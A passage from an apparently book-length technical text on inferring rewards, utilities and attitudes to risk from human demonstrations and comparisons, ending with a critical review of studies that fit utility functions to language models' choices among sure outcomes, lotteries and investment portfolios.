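Skalse and colleagues prove this for every action whose outcome probabilities change. Their proof applies whenever the data depend on the rewards only through the expected returns of actions, as the demonstrations of an optimal or Boltzmann-rational expert do. The learned reward can then be arbitrarily wrong in the new environment, even though it leads to optimal behaviour in the old one. Boltzmann comparisons of finished fragments would avoid this problem, because a person would directly compare arriving early with getting stuck. But they would provide no information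 about a transition that was impossible during training, such as meeting a toll on the shortcut.

The theorem depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, one cannot divide the shortcut's reward differently between its two outcomes. Skalse and colleagues warn that this assumption may be false. Treating "stuck in traffic" as a separate state with its own reward preserves the simpler definition, but the learner may have no data about that state.

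Demonstrations from a second environment can provide the missing information. If the driver's behaviour in the new city shows that the shortcut has an expected reward of 2.6 there, we have two equations for the two unknown values, and only 3 and −1 satisfy both. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. Its method first collects demonstrations in every available environment, then picks those that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers.

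The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids that have the same kinds of cell but different layouts. Feedback in the first grid yields a reward that works in both, but even unlimited feedback in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

### Ordinal and cardinal feedback for language models

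Developers of language models cannot know what users will ask, so choosing a model resembles choosing one of Savage's acts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make this comparison explicit by treating prompts as states and responses as outcomes. They let the value of a response depend on the prompt.

Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another has better style or spelling on two other prompts. If people say only which response is better, the second model wins on two prompts out of three. If the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements 0.2 each, the first model is far better. They prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from such comparisons. Two developers who agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more would supply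 identical data, even though they want different models.

Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ways of solving problems. Suppose a model must use one strategy for three questions because it can't identify the hard one in advance. Answering directly scores 1, 1 and 0, while working cautiously and backtracking when necessary scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The direct strategy wins two of the three comparisons, but the cautious one has the higher total, 2.6 against 2.

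Zhao and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro act as a human annotator and compare correct answers with and without backtracking on 50 questions. It usually chose the answer without backtracking. Human annotators might choose differently, but if they share this tendency, training on their comparisons will teach models not to backtrack, even though backtracking helps with hard questions.

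Zhao and colleagues also prove that any training algorithm does badly for some utilities, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The resulting model is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies. This is the worst case, so the typical loss could be much smaller. Adding relatively few numerical scores would also keep the loss within a constant factor, because the number of scores needs to grow only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

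Noise in people's choices is a less promising remedy here than it was in the theorems. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers one without dangerous medical advice. A Bradley-Terry model would therefore treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, so they don't show how consistently anyone prefers one to the other.

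A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs, but those comparisons usually come from different people. If 73% of people always prefer B to A and 88% always prefer C to B, the fitted values for A, B and C are still 0, 1 and 3, even though each person chooses consistently and the values don't measure anyone's strength of preference.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much average utility this pooling can lose. It assumes each user follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, and divides the best achievable average utility by the average the trained model achieves. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that comparisons cannot identify exactly which response has the highest total utility, though a model trained on them may still come close. It also cites a proof that if each annotator makes only one comparison,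 every method of combining the answers falls short for some set of utilities.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked for cardinal judgments. Five annotators said how much they would pay to get the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs. In a small test, the two models being compared differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which they preferred overall. Training on the stated sums favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

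When used to train a full chatbot, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. Weighted by how much annotators would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on the sums did worse on style, as expected if it gives style less weight.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two responses, but it doesn't restrict how values vary from one pair to another. Whitfill and Slocum are therefore mistaken when they also argue that the model must be wrong because the stated sums cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would.

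The sums of money that annotators state for sure improvements are still a riskless utility. The proof that they lead to the best model assumes that an improvement worth $5 counts as much as five improvements worth $1, and that developers want the highest average value. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of making an error that people would pay $100 to avoid, and another always has a flaw that they would pay $1.50 to avoid. The average loss is $1 for the first model and $1.50 for the second, so the method selects the first. A developer who especially wants to avoid the serious error might choose the second, but the stated sums would not reveal that preference. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work infer cardinal values from choices among lotteries.

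## Learning a person's attitude to risk along with the reward

A learner that assumes people are risk-neutral has to attribute every cautious choice to the reward. If a driver avoids a shortcut that might leave her in traffic, the learner infers that she hates traffic. It may then send her on a long detour around a queue she would rather have sat in. The obvious remedy is to model her attitude to risk separately and infer it along with the reward.

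### A utility for the whole return

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, keep the usual reward function but apply an increasing utility *U* to the whole return. They assume that the demonstrator chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

*U*(*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*_H),

where *H* is the number of steps and nothing is discounted. A linear *U* gives the risk-neutral demonstrator of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The return plays the part of the riskless utility *f* and *U* the part of *g*, so a *U* that flattens makes her averse to risk.

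Like *g*, *U* makes no difference when every action has a certain result, so demonstrations can reveal it only where chance is involved.

In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, a person can take €50 for sure or gamble on €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they already have €1,000. With even odds, a square-root utility gives this pattern. Starting from nothing, the €50 is worth √50 = 7.07 and the gamble ½√150 = 6.12. Starting from €1,000, the €50 is worth √1,050 = 32.40 and the gamble ½(√1,150 + √1,000) = 32.77. An exponential *U* could not give this pattern, because it makes the person's attitude to risk independent of what she already has. The usual models of demonstrators could not give it either, because in them her action depends only on the current state and not on her earnings so far.

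### What one environment leaves open

Suppose someone with no earnings takes a sure €50 over an even chance of €150 or nothing. If *U*(0) is 0 and *U*(150) is 1, her choice shows only that *U*(50) is at least 0.5. When the chance of winning €150 rises to 70%, she will gamble if *U*(50) is 0.55 but not if it is 0.9.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities that fit the same demonstrations can have entirely different optimal policies once the probabilities or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal for one can be much worse for the other. A system that picks one of the fitting utilities and optimises it may therefore imitate the person badly.

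Demonstrations in other environments narrow the range. If she takes the €50 when the chance of winning is 60% and gambles when it is 70%, *U*(50) lies between 0.6 and 0.7. Continuing this way is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, with demonstrations in place of answers. Lazzati and Metelli prove that her optimal policies in every possible environment would determine *U* completely, as long as there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. Nobody could collect all those demonstrations, and the theorem doesn't establish how many would be enough in practice.

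They also give two algorithms for limited data. CATY-UL tests a proposed utility. In each environment, it estimates how far the demonstrator's expected utility falls short of the highest achievable. It accepts the proposal if the total shortfall across environments is small. TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility that passes this test. It starts with a guess and computes the best policy for it. It then lowers the utility of returns that this policy produces more often than the demonstrator does, raises the utility of returns that the demonstrator produces more often, and repeats. Both algorithms have guarantees that, with enough samples, their results are probably close to correct.

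### Fifteen people and five decisions

To test the model, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab how they would play a game with five decisions and four levels. Players started at the second level. The first action kept them at their level and paid €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level. The second paid nothing but gave them a one in three chance of moving up. The third paid twice as much as the first but had a one in five chance of moving them down, unless they were already at the bottom. Participants said what they would do in 33 situations that differed in level, stage and money earned so far.

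Ten of the 15 participants changed their action depending on how much they had earned, which neither a linear nor an exponential utility for money would predict. But a single careless answer could put someone in this group. The rewards were also sums of money, so a *U* fitted to them combines a participant's attitude to risk with the falling value of each extra euro.

Lazzati and Metelli also compared several utilities by calculating what percentage of the best achievable expected utility each participant's policy lost under each one. The average loss was 28% with a linear (risk-neutral) utility, 13% with a square root and 45% with a square. They conclude that the square root describes the participants better than risk neutrality does.

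But this measure favours utility curves that flatten as returns rise. Even with no risk involved, someone who gets 72% of the best possible return loses 28% on the linear scale, 15% on the square-root scale and 48% on the square scale. These figures are so close to the reported ones that we can learn little from the comparison about the participants' attitudes to risk. Counting how many of their answers each utility predicts would be fairer.

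Each participant also said, for various sure sums, what chance of winning €5,000 (and otherwise nothing) would be equally good. Utilities from these answers gave an average loss of 22%. One participant's loss fell from 56% with the linear utility to 2% with their own, while another's rose from 58% to 76%. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people may not be able to apply the utility they use for a single gamble to a series of decisions. Two participants' policies fitted all the utilities almost perfectly, so their demonstrations revealed hardly anything about their attitude to risk.

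### A taste for safety or a dislike of risk

The reward was known in these experiments, and Lazzati and Metelli leave learning both the reward and *U* to future work. Learning both is harder because a change in one can have the same effect on choices as a change in the other.

Suppose the driver can take the main road, or a shortcut that is equally likely to be clear or jammed. A jammed trip is worth 0 to her and a clear one 1. She takes the main road. She may be risk-neutral and value the main road at 0.7 because it is safe and quiet. Or she may value it at only 0.4 but be averse to risk, with an exponential *U* and an α of about 2.6, so that *U*(0.4) is about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

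On either explanation, she will take the shortcut only if its chance of being clear is above 70%. The two explanations also predict the same choice in every other gamble among these three results, so watching her make single trips in more cities would not help tell them apart.

A choice without risk would separate them. Suppose a roadworks notice says the shortcut will be clear on Monday and jammed on Tuesday, and her employer asks her to choose one route for both days. Taking the shortcut twice is worth 1. If the main road is worth 0.7, taking it twice is worth 1.4, so she chooses the main road. If the main road is worth 0.4, taking it twice is worth only 0.8, so she chooses the shortcut. *U* cannot affect this choice because the outcomes of both plans are certain.

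In this model, we can therefore learn the scale of the reward from choices among sure plans, and then learn the curvature of *U* from choices among gambles. As with Ana's two summers, this works only if the value of the two trips together is the sum of their separate values.

### Weights and reference points

One can also represent a dislike of risk by changing the probabilities. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) assume that a driver considers a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by its highest expected cost across the set. Suppose that following another car closely costs 10 if the car brakes and 0 otherwise, while keeping back always costs 4. If the driver considers only the true probability of braking, 0.3, following closely has an expected cost of 3, so she stays close. If her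 set also includes a probability of 0.5, the highest expected cost is 5, so she keeps back. A larger set makes her more cautious, and a driver who considers every possible distribution plans for the worst case.

If a person's choices follow a coherent risk measure, adding the same sure amount to every option never changes what she chooses. Coherent risk measures therefore can't describe someone who gambles only when she already has €1,000.

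When the costs are known, each choice the driver makes rules out some of the possible sets. When the costs are unknown, her choices depend on products of two weights, one for an event and one for a kind of cost, such as lagging behind or coming too close. Singh and colleagues assume that the cost weights add up to one and are the same whatever the other car does. The weight of an event is then the sum of its products over all the kinds of cost.

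Their assumption resembles the state-independence that Savage needed to separate belief from utility. If coming too close bothers the driver more when the other car brakes than when it changes lanes, the method will wrongly attribute part of her dislike to pessimism about braking. Even when the assumption holds, the separation is only approximate, because the algorithm does not force its estimates to be exact products.

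Singh and colleagues tested a version of the approach for sequences of decisions on ten people in a driving simulator. Participants had to follow a car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car randomly kept going, sped up, slowed down or changed lanes. After a minute of practice, the researchers used one minute of driving to fit the model and another to test it. Some participants stayed very close, while one kept about six car lengths back on average. Singh and colleagues report that their model predicted the driving better than a risk-neutral one, especially when a collision was possible.

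This evidence comes from real behaviour, and the test used new data, so overfitting alone is unlikely to explain the better predictions. Something other than an attitude to risk still could. Nobody told the participants the probabilities, but the risk-neutral model assumed that they used the true ones, so someone who overestimated how often the car would brake would look risk averse. Both models also fixed in advance how the penalty for coming too close depends on distance, and fitted only its weight. If participants thought a crash was far worse than that curve allowed, a pessimistic set of probabilities could have made up for the error.

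*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) instead uses value functions like those of prospect theory. The agent compares what it gets from an action, including the prospects in its new state, with what it expected. Falling short of that expectation can count for more than exceeding it by the same amount, and the value function can curve differently for gains and losses.

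In Ratliff and Mazumdar's first test, simulated agents crossed a grid with good and bad squares, where each move had a 7% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner knew the rewards and inferred the value function. Ratliff and Mazumdar measured how much probability would have to move between actions to turn the learned policy into the agent's own. When the learner assumed the right kind of value function, the average was below 5% for every agent. When it fit an exponential function to an agent that was cautious about gains and bold about losses, the average was 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for the right kind of function, because an exponential can't curve one way for gains and the other way for losses.

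In their other test, passengers could take a ride at the current price or wait for the price to change. The prices and travel times came from real data for Washington, D.C., but the passengers were simulated. The learned policies again came close to the simulated passengers' policies. These results show that the method can recover an attitude when people behave as it assumes, but not that people do behave that way or that the learned attitude would predict behaviour in a different environment. Even the exponential function reproduced the agent's most likely path across the grid.

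### Choosing the next question

A learner that can choose the environments can pick informative ones. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, start with a finite list of candidates, each made up of a cost function, a way of weighting good and bad outcomes and, for long-run decisions, a discount rate. The learner designs an environment, and the person shows what she would do there. The worse her choice would be if a candidate were true, the more credibility that candidate loses, so a single mistake doesn't eliminate the right one.

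For the driver, the list might contain a risk-neutral candidate who values the main road at 0.7 and a risk-averse one who values it at 0.4. The question about Monday and Tuesday is enough to tell them apart, which no question about a single trip can do. Under technical assumptions, Cheng and colleagues prove that some environment separates any two candidates in their model, and that choosing environments at random eventually identifies the true candidate. In their simulations, choosing environments carefully was much faster.

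One intended use is automated investment advice, where the adviser could ask a client which of two random losses she would rather bear. Her true attitude has to be on the list of candidates, or at least close to one of them, which Cheng and colleagues accept as a simplification for early work. A bigger worry is that answers may shift systematically, as Hershey and Schoemaker found when they used people's earlier answers in later questions. An adaptive questionnaire that treats such shifts as occasional mistakes could give high confidence to the wrong candidate.

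### Goals and the way people pursue them

All these methods restrict how a person's goals can lead to her behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't justify any such restriction. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour. For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

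The driver might want to arrive early and plan well. She might instead want to get stuck, but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would get her stuck. Or she might want nothing and take the main road by reflex. All three descriptions would predict the same choices even if we observed her in every possible environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description would not rule out the absurd ones, which are about as simple as any. Every description that fits her behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. Given a program that does this, adding "and she wants nothing" takes only a few more lines. A realistic account of her goals and biases contains more information than that, so it will probably be longer.

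The theorems about identifying *U* don't contradict this argument, because they assume from the start that the person maximises an expected utility that rises with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's point is that such assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the person's behaviour. They could accept the reply that these assumptions are often uncontroversial. Hardly anyone would doubt that the driver prefers a clear road to a jam, and she can tell us so.

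Another reply is to learn the planner from tasks where we already know the person's goal. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network as the planner, so they did not have to specify the biases in advance. Lazzati and Metelli object that this needs many demonstrations, possibly in several environments, and does not yield a simple utility that transfers to new situations. The method also assumes that people plan the same way whether or not we know their goal, but someone who takes risks for points in a game may be cautious with her savings.

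Even after we rule out the absurd descriptions, two people can agree that the driver's *U* is curved and disagree about whether the curve is part of what she wants or a flaw in how she pursues it. More data about her choices will not settle this, but a system that acts for her has to treat the curve as one or the other.

### Copying an attitude or correcting it

The system could copy the driver's *U*, or it could treat her caution as a bias and maximise the expected return. Lazzati and Metelli choose copying by defining successful imitation as performing well under the demonstrator's own *U*.

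The best argument for copying her attitude to risk is that she has to live with the result. How much certainty to give up for a better average isn't a factual question on which the system knows more than she does, and Buchak argues that a rational person may answer it cautiously. Harsanyi and Broome's view also gives a reason not to correct her attitude, because it treats the curve as part of her values, so a system that removes the curve will misjudge what is good for her. Correction makes sense only if the riskless scale is right and the curve is a mistake.

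Sometimes a person's attitude to risk is clearly a mistake. If she turns down a treatment because she thinks a two-thirds chance of success is little better than even, the system should use the real probability. Her answers may also conflict with one another, as they did for Hershey and Schoemaker's participants. There is then no single attitude to copy, and any consistent system will override some of her answers. This is the strongest case for correction, because the reason to depart from her choices comes from the choices themselves.

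Repeated gambles are often used to argue for correcting a person's attitude to risk, but they are a reason not to apply that attitude to each gamble separately. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. A system that refuses 100 such gambles on her behalf gives up $5,000 on average, though accepting them all would carry a less than one in 2,000 chance of losing money overall. With linear utility and Buchak's *r*(*p*) = *p*², a single gamble is worth −$25 to her, while the total from all 100 is worth about $4,150. A system that applies her attitude to the total, as Lazzati and Metelli apply *U* to the whole return, would therefore accept the series.

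Copying a person's attitude to risk is harder to defend when other people bear the risk. An automated car that followed other cars as closely as the boldest participant did in the driving simulator would endanger the people in front, who never agreed to that risk.

When the risk is her own, the system can show her the conflict and let her decide. Savage wrote in 1954 that he had first answered Allais's questions as most people do, choosing A and D. He then set out the options in a table, ticket by ticket, saw that they differed in the same way in both choices, and changed D to C. Another person might study the same table and keep her answers. She would have considered the objection and rejected it, so a system that overrode her would be relying on its designer's view of rationality.

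## Language models tested on sure outcomes and lotteries

Researchers have begun to fit utilities to the choices of language models, which are convenient subjects. The juice experiment had only two monkeys, and human participants get tired and remember their earlier answers. A language model can answer thousands of questions about sure outcomes and lotteries, each in a fresh session, so one answer can't influence the next. For some models, researchers can also read the exact probability of each answer instead of estimating it from repeated choices.

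However, a model never receives what it chooses. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked the model Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30. It reasoned that it could not receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

### Utilities from pairs of sure outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented every pair in both orders.

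They then fitted a random utility model with normally distributed noise, as Thurstone had. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and its own variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so only 69% of the time. The fit can tell a noisy outcome from a mediocre one, because the model will be inconsistent about the noisy outcome in many different pairs. This is an improvement on the juice experiment, which had to assume that the noise was the same for every amount.

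In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, and the fitted utilities predicted new choices better in larger models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, obtained similar results with seven newer models. For each model, they fitted separate utilities for four kinds of outcome: policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average and 88.9% at worst.

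These accuracies are good evidence of a stable ranking, but not of the size of the utility differences between outcomes, because a prediction counts as correct whenever the model chooses the outcome with the higher fitted utility.

The distances depend on how often a model makes each choice, and these frequencies can mislead because models favour certain answer labels. When GPT-4o has no strong preference, it tends to choose "A" whichever outcome comes first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to choose "B". Mazeika and colleagues think this is how models express indifference when the question doesn't offer it as an answer. They average over both orders, so such a pair counts as 50–50, and the resulting utilities fit the models' other choices much better. Tak and colleagues count the same behaviour as a violation of completeness.

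Averaging choice rates over both orders removes the advantage of the favoured letter, but it can distort the utility scale. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing an outcome equal that outcome's utility advantage, plus 3 if it comes first or minus 3 if it comes second. If one outcome is better by 1, the model chooses it 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, which corresponds to a utility difference of only 0.2 in the logistic model. A true difference of 4 gives an average of about 87%, which corresponds to 1.9, so a difference four times as large appears about nine times as large.

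Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids this distortion. In the first case the log-odds are 4 and −2, which average to the correct difference of 1. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use this correction for models whose answer probabilities they can read.

### Comparing lotteries with averages

Mazeika and colleagues next had the models compare lotteries, such as one with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The researchers used these choices to fit a utility to each lottery, as they had for sure outcomes. They then compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes, weighted by probability. Expected utility theory requires the two to be equal.

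This directly tests whether *g*, the function from riskless to risky utility, is a straight line. If it is, a coin toss between outcomes with fitted utilities of 0 and 1 should have a fitted utility of 0.5. If *g* is exponential with an α of 2, the toss's fitted utility should be about 0.28.

The average gap between the two numbers was smaller in more capable models, as measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues found the same trend for implicit lotteries, where the model has to judge the probabilities itself. For example, a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election is a lottery over the possible candidates, and its utility was close to the average of their utilities. Across models, the gap for implicit lotteries had a correlation of −0.68 with MMLU scores, so these scores account for a little under half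 of its variation. The correlation doesn't measure how far the best models still are from expected utility, and Mazeika and colleagues show that distance only in charts.

The gap can also shrink without any change in a model's attitude to risk. When a weak model answers erratically, its fitted utilities are inaccurate, and the gap will shrink as its answers become steadier. A model that consistently disliked risk would value most lotteries below their averages, but Mazeika and colleagues averaged the absolute gaps, which hides their direction.

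The average gap also depends on which lotteries are tested. With an α of 2, a toss between outcomes at 0 and 1 falls 0.22 short of its average, while a toss between outcomes at 0.4 and 0.6 falls only 0.01 short. A test with many lotteries between similar outcomes would therefore produce a small average gap even for a model that is clearly averse to risk.

### Whether the models weigh probabilities

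A model could match the averages without weighing outcomes by their probabilities. A lottery's description mentions all of its outcomes, so a model that reacted to each phrase and blended the reactions would place an even chance of two outcomes about halfway between them, as expected utility does. Changing the probabilities while keeping the outcomes the same would distinguish the two explanations. As the chance of the better outcome rises from 10% to 90%, expected utility moves from one tenth to nine tenths of the way from the worse outcome's utility to the better one's, while a blend of phrases should hardly move.

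Mazeika and colleagues argue from the results for implicit lotteries that models do more than mechanically apply stated probabilities. The election example is weak evidence for this. If a model's utilities for the main Democratic candidates are about equal, every weighted average of them is about the same. Its utility for "a Democrat wins" will probably also be close to that value, whether or not it takes the candidates' chances into account.

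Another of their experiments used 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. The first situation might lead to the good ending with a probability of 70% and the second with 20%. If the good ending has a utility of 1 and the bad one 0, the starting situations should have utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. As a control, the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, and the fit was poor.

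So the utilities reflect how events are usually connected. But working hard and getting promoted also have similar positive associations, and a model that rated each situation by those associations would produce the same result.

A stricter test would use sure choices alone to predict a model's choices about particular gambles. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utility for *N* units of something, such as lives saved, often closely follows *a* ln *N* + *b*. They used such curves to calculate exchange rates, including an estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a logarithmic curve for lives also held under risk, the model would value saving ten people for sure the same as an even chance of saving one person or 100, because ln 10 is halfway between ln 1 and ln 100. It would therefore choose saving 11 people for sure over that gamble, which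 saves 50.5 on average.

A model that multiplied lives by probabilities would choose the gamble. Its sure choices could still follow the logarithmic curve if, for example, it often chose inconsistently between saving 90 and 100 people but rarely between saving one and 11. The curve would then describe how easily the model distinguishes the outcomes, as may have happened with the monkeys and the lines on their screen.

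### Attitudes to risk in portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster measured attitudes to risk from choices among risky options only. They asked 12 language models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the return varies. The models had to answer at once with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a return of *x* percent has utility *x* − β*x*², so the expected utility of a portfolio is

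μ − β(μ² + σ²).

A positive β means that the model is averse to risk.

For seven of the models, Buchanan and Foster could read the logits, the internal scores that determine the probability of each possible answer. The difference between the logits for "A" and "B" gives the log-odds of choosing A, which they set equal to the difference in expected utility multiplied by a constant κ. A setting called temperature determines how much randomness the program adds when it picks an answer, and this noise is exactly logistic. With people and monkeys, the form of the noise is only an assumption. Even when the form is known, the averages of the scores may not predict choices among lotteries.

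All 12 models were averse to risk, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. A model would prefer a portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35% to one with 6% and 15% only if its β were below 6/1,108, or about 0.0054. The estimates therefore imply that GPT-4o, with a β of 0.007, prefers the safer portfolio, while GPT-4o mini, with a β of 0.004, prefers the riskier one.

We can't use these utilities for sure returns without checking them. For the most cautious model, Ministral 3, *x* − β*x*² reaches its maximum at a return of about 44%, so a sure return of 60% would be worse than a sure 44%. We doubt the model would choose that way. The formula may describe its choices among these portfolios well only because the model penalizes a high standard deviation. None of the portfolios had a certain return, so the experiment could not show whether the same utility function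 describes both sure and risky choices.

For some models, the estimates also depended on irrelevant details of presentation. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091 with the original question but only 0.0002 when the same portfolios appeared in a compact table. Gemma 4 31B's β was much more stable, ranging from 0.0044 to 0.0050 across three wordings.

When both options were the same portfolio, most of the models strongly favoured one position. Buchanan and Foster write that this has no economic consequence, because the model gets the same portfolio either way. But their appendix reports that position also decided some choices between different portfolios. They presented each pair in both orders to the seven models whose scores they could read, and counted how often a model chose the same position both times:

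| Kind of pair | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% |
| One portfolio has a higher return but more risk | 14% |
| Both portfolios have about the same fitted utility | 42% |

Position therefore matters most when the options are close in value. These pairs are also the most useful for measuring a model's attitude to risk, because its point of indifference lies among them.

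Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others often changed the relative odds of choosing the original two. Buchanan and Foster measure this with an index that equals 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. The averages ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. The index partly measures how strongly a model reacts to the portfolios. Llama's κ was 0.04 and Gemma 4's was 1.48, so the same change in utility changes Gemma 4's log-odds almost 40 times as much as Llama's.

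Buchanan and Foster also trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each to have a chosen attitude to risk. The targets for β were 0.0001 and 0.0045, and the estimates on new portfolios were 0.00009 and 0.0046. Both target utilities rank all sure returns below 111% in the same order. If the two copies follow their targets, no one can tell from how they rank those returns which copy will take more risk.

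### Language models that reason before they answer

Tak and colleagues tested the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence in models that answered immediately and in models that first wrote out their reasoning. The models that reasoned satisfied the axioms more often. In one example of the continuity test, a model chose between $20 for sure and a lottery that paid either $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rose in steps of 5%, and the model passed if it switched from the sure sum to the lottery only once.

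But the example questions for continuity and independence told the model to maximise its monetary gain. With that instruction, the right answer is to switch when the chance of $30 passes 50%. Someone who disliked risk might wait until 70%, which would also satisfy continuity. The test therefore shows that a model can calculate averages and follow an instruction consistently, but provides little evidence about the model's own attitude to risk.

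In a separate experiment that specified no goal, Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was within 15% of that amount. When it reasoned first, the model almost always chose the option with the higher average payoff. Its fitted utility for money was close to a straight line, and it gave outcomes weights close to their stated probabilities.

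In the portfolio experiment, Buchanan and Foster let four models reason before choosing, but this didn't make them neutral to risk. The estimated β fell in two models and rose in the other two, including Qwen3-8B, where it went from 0.0031 to 0.0039. The question may explain part of the difference between the studies. Choosing between a sure sum and a gamble looks like an exercise in calculating averages, whereas the portfolio question already gives the average return, and investment advice usually treats volatility as bad.

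Qwen3-4B's choices also changed when the probabilities were unknown. It strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. If it was maximising its average payoff, it must have treated the unknown chance as below 50%.

A prompt could change the model's attitude to risk even when the probabilities were stated. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act frightened, it almost never gambled. One moral question offered a choice between saving one life for sure and a 25% chance of saving five lives with a 75% chance of saving three. When told to act angry, the model calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average and chose it. When told to act frightened, it made the same calculation but chose to save one life, although the other option would have saved at least three. A utility fitted under one prompt may therefore predict the same model's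 choices poorly under another.

### From stated choices to behaviour

A model might choose consistently among sure outcomes and lotteries but not act on those choices. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is much better than chance when there are many paintings, but the models were still only stating a choice, not acting on it.

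Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For each task, they compared work done for an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking with work done for one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome each had been written for.

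The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with an even split. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. The models could do better, though, because work from a prompt that urged them to make an effort won 76.8% of the time against work from a prompt without this encouragement. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%.

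Zhou and Ackerman report that models did no better work when offered a preferred outcome than when offered no outcome. This comparison matters because the two outcomes on offer were often both good. A model that prefers saving people of one nationality may still want to save people of another, so it would have a reason to work hard for either. The models did respond when winning would fund something harmful. Their work then won only 40.5% of the time against work with no stated consequence, even after the researchers removed refusals. Training against helping with harmful projects could explain this, even if the models aren't trying to maximise a utility.

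The competition was also a lottery, because better work could raise the chance of winning but not guarantee it. If extra effort raised this chance from 50% to 52%, its expected benefit would be only 2% of the utility difference between winning and losing, and even a strong preference for winning might not make the effort worthwhile. So the result counts against the idea that fitted utilities motivate models in ordinary writing tasks, but it doesn't show whether a model would act on them when its actions clearly changed the odds. One could test this by giving a model a task with two possible actions, stating how likely each is to bring about outcomes the model has already ranked, and seeing which action it takes.
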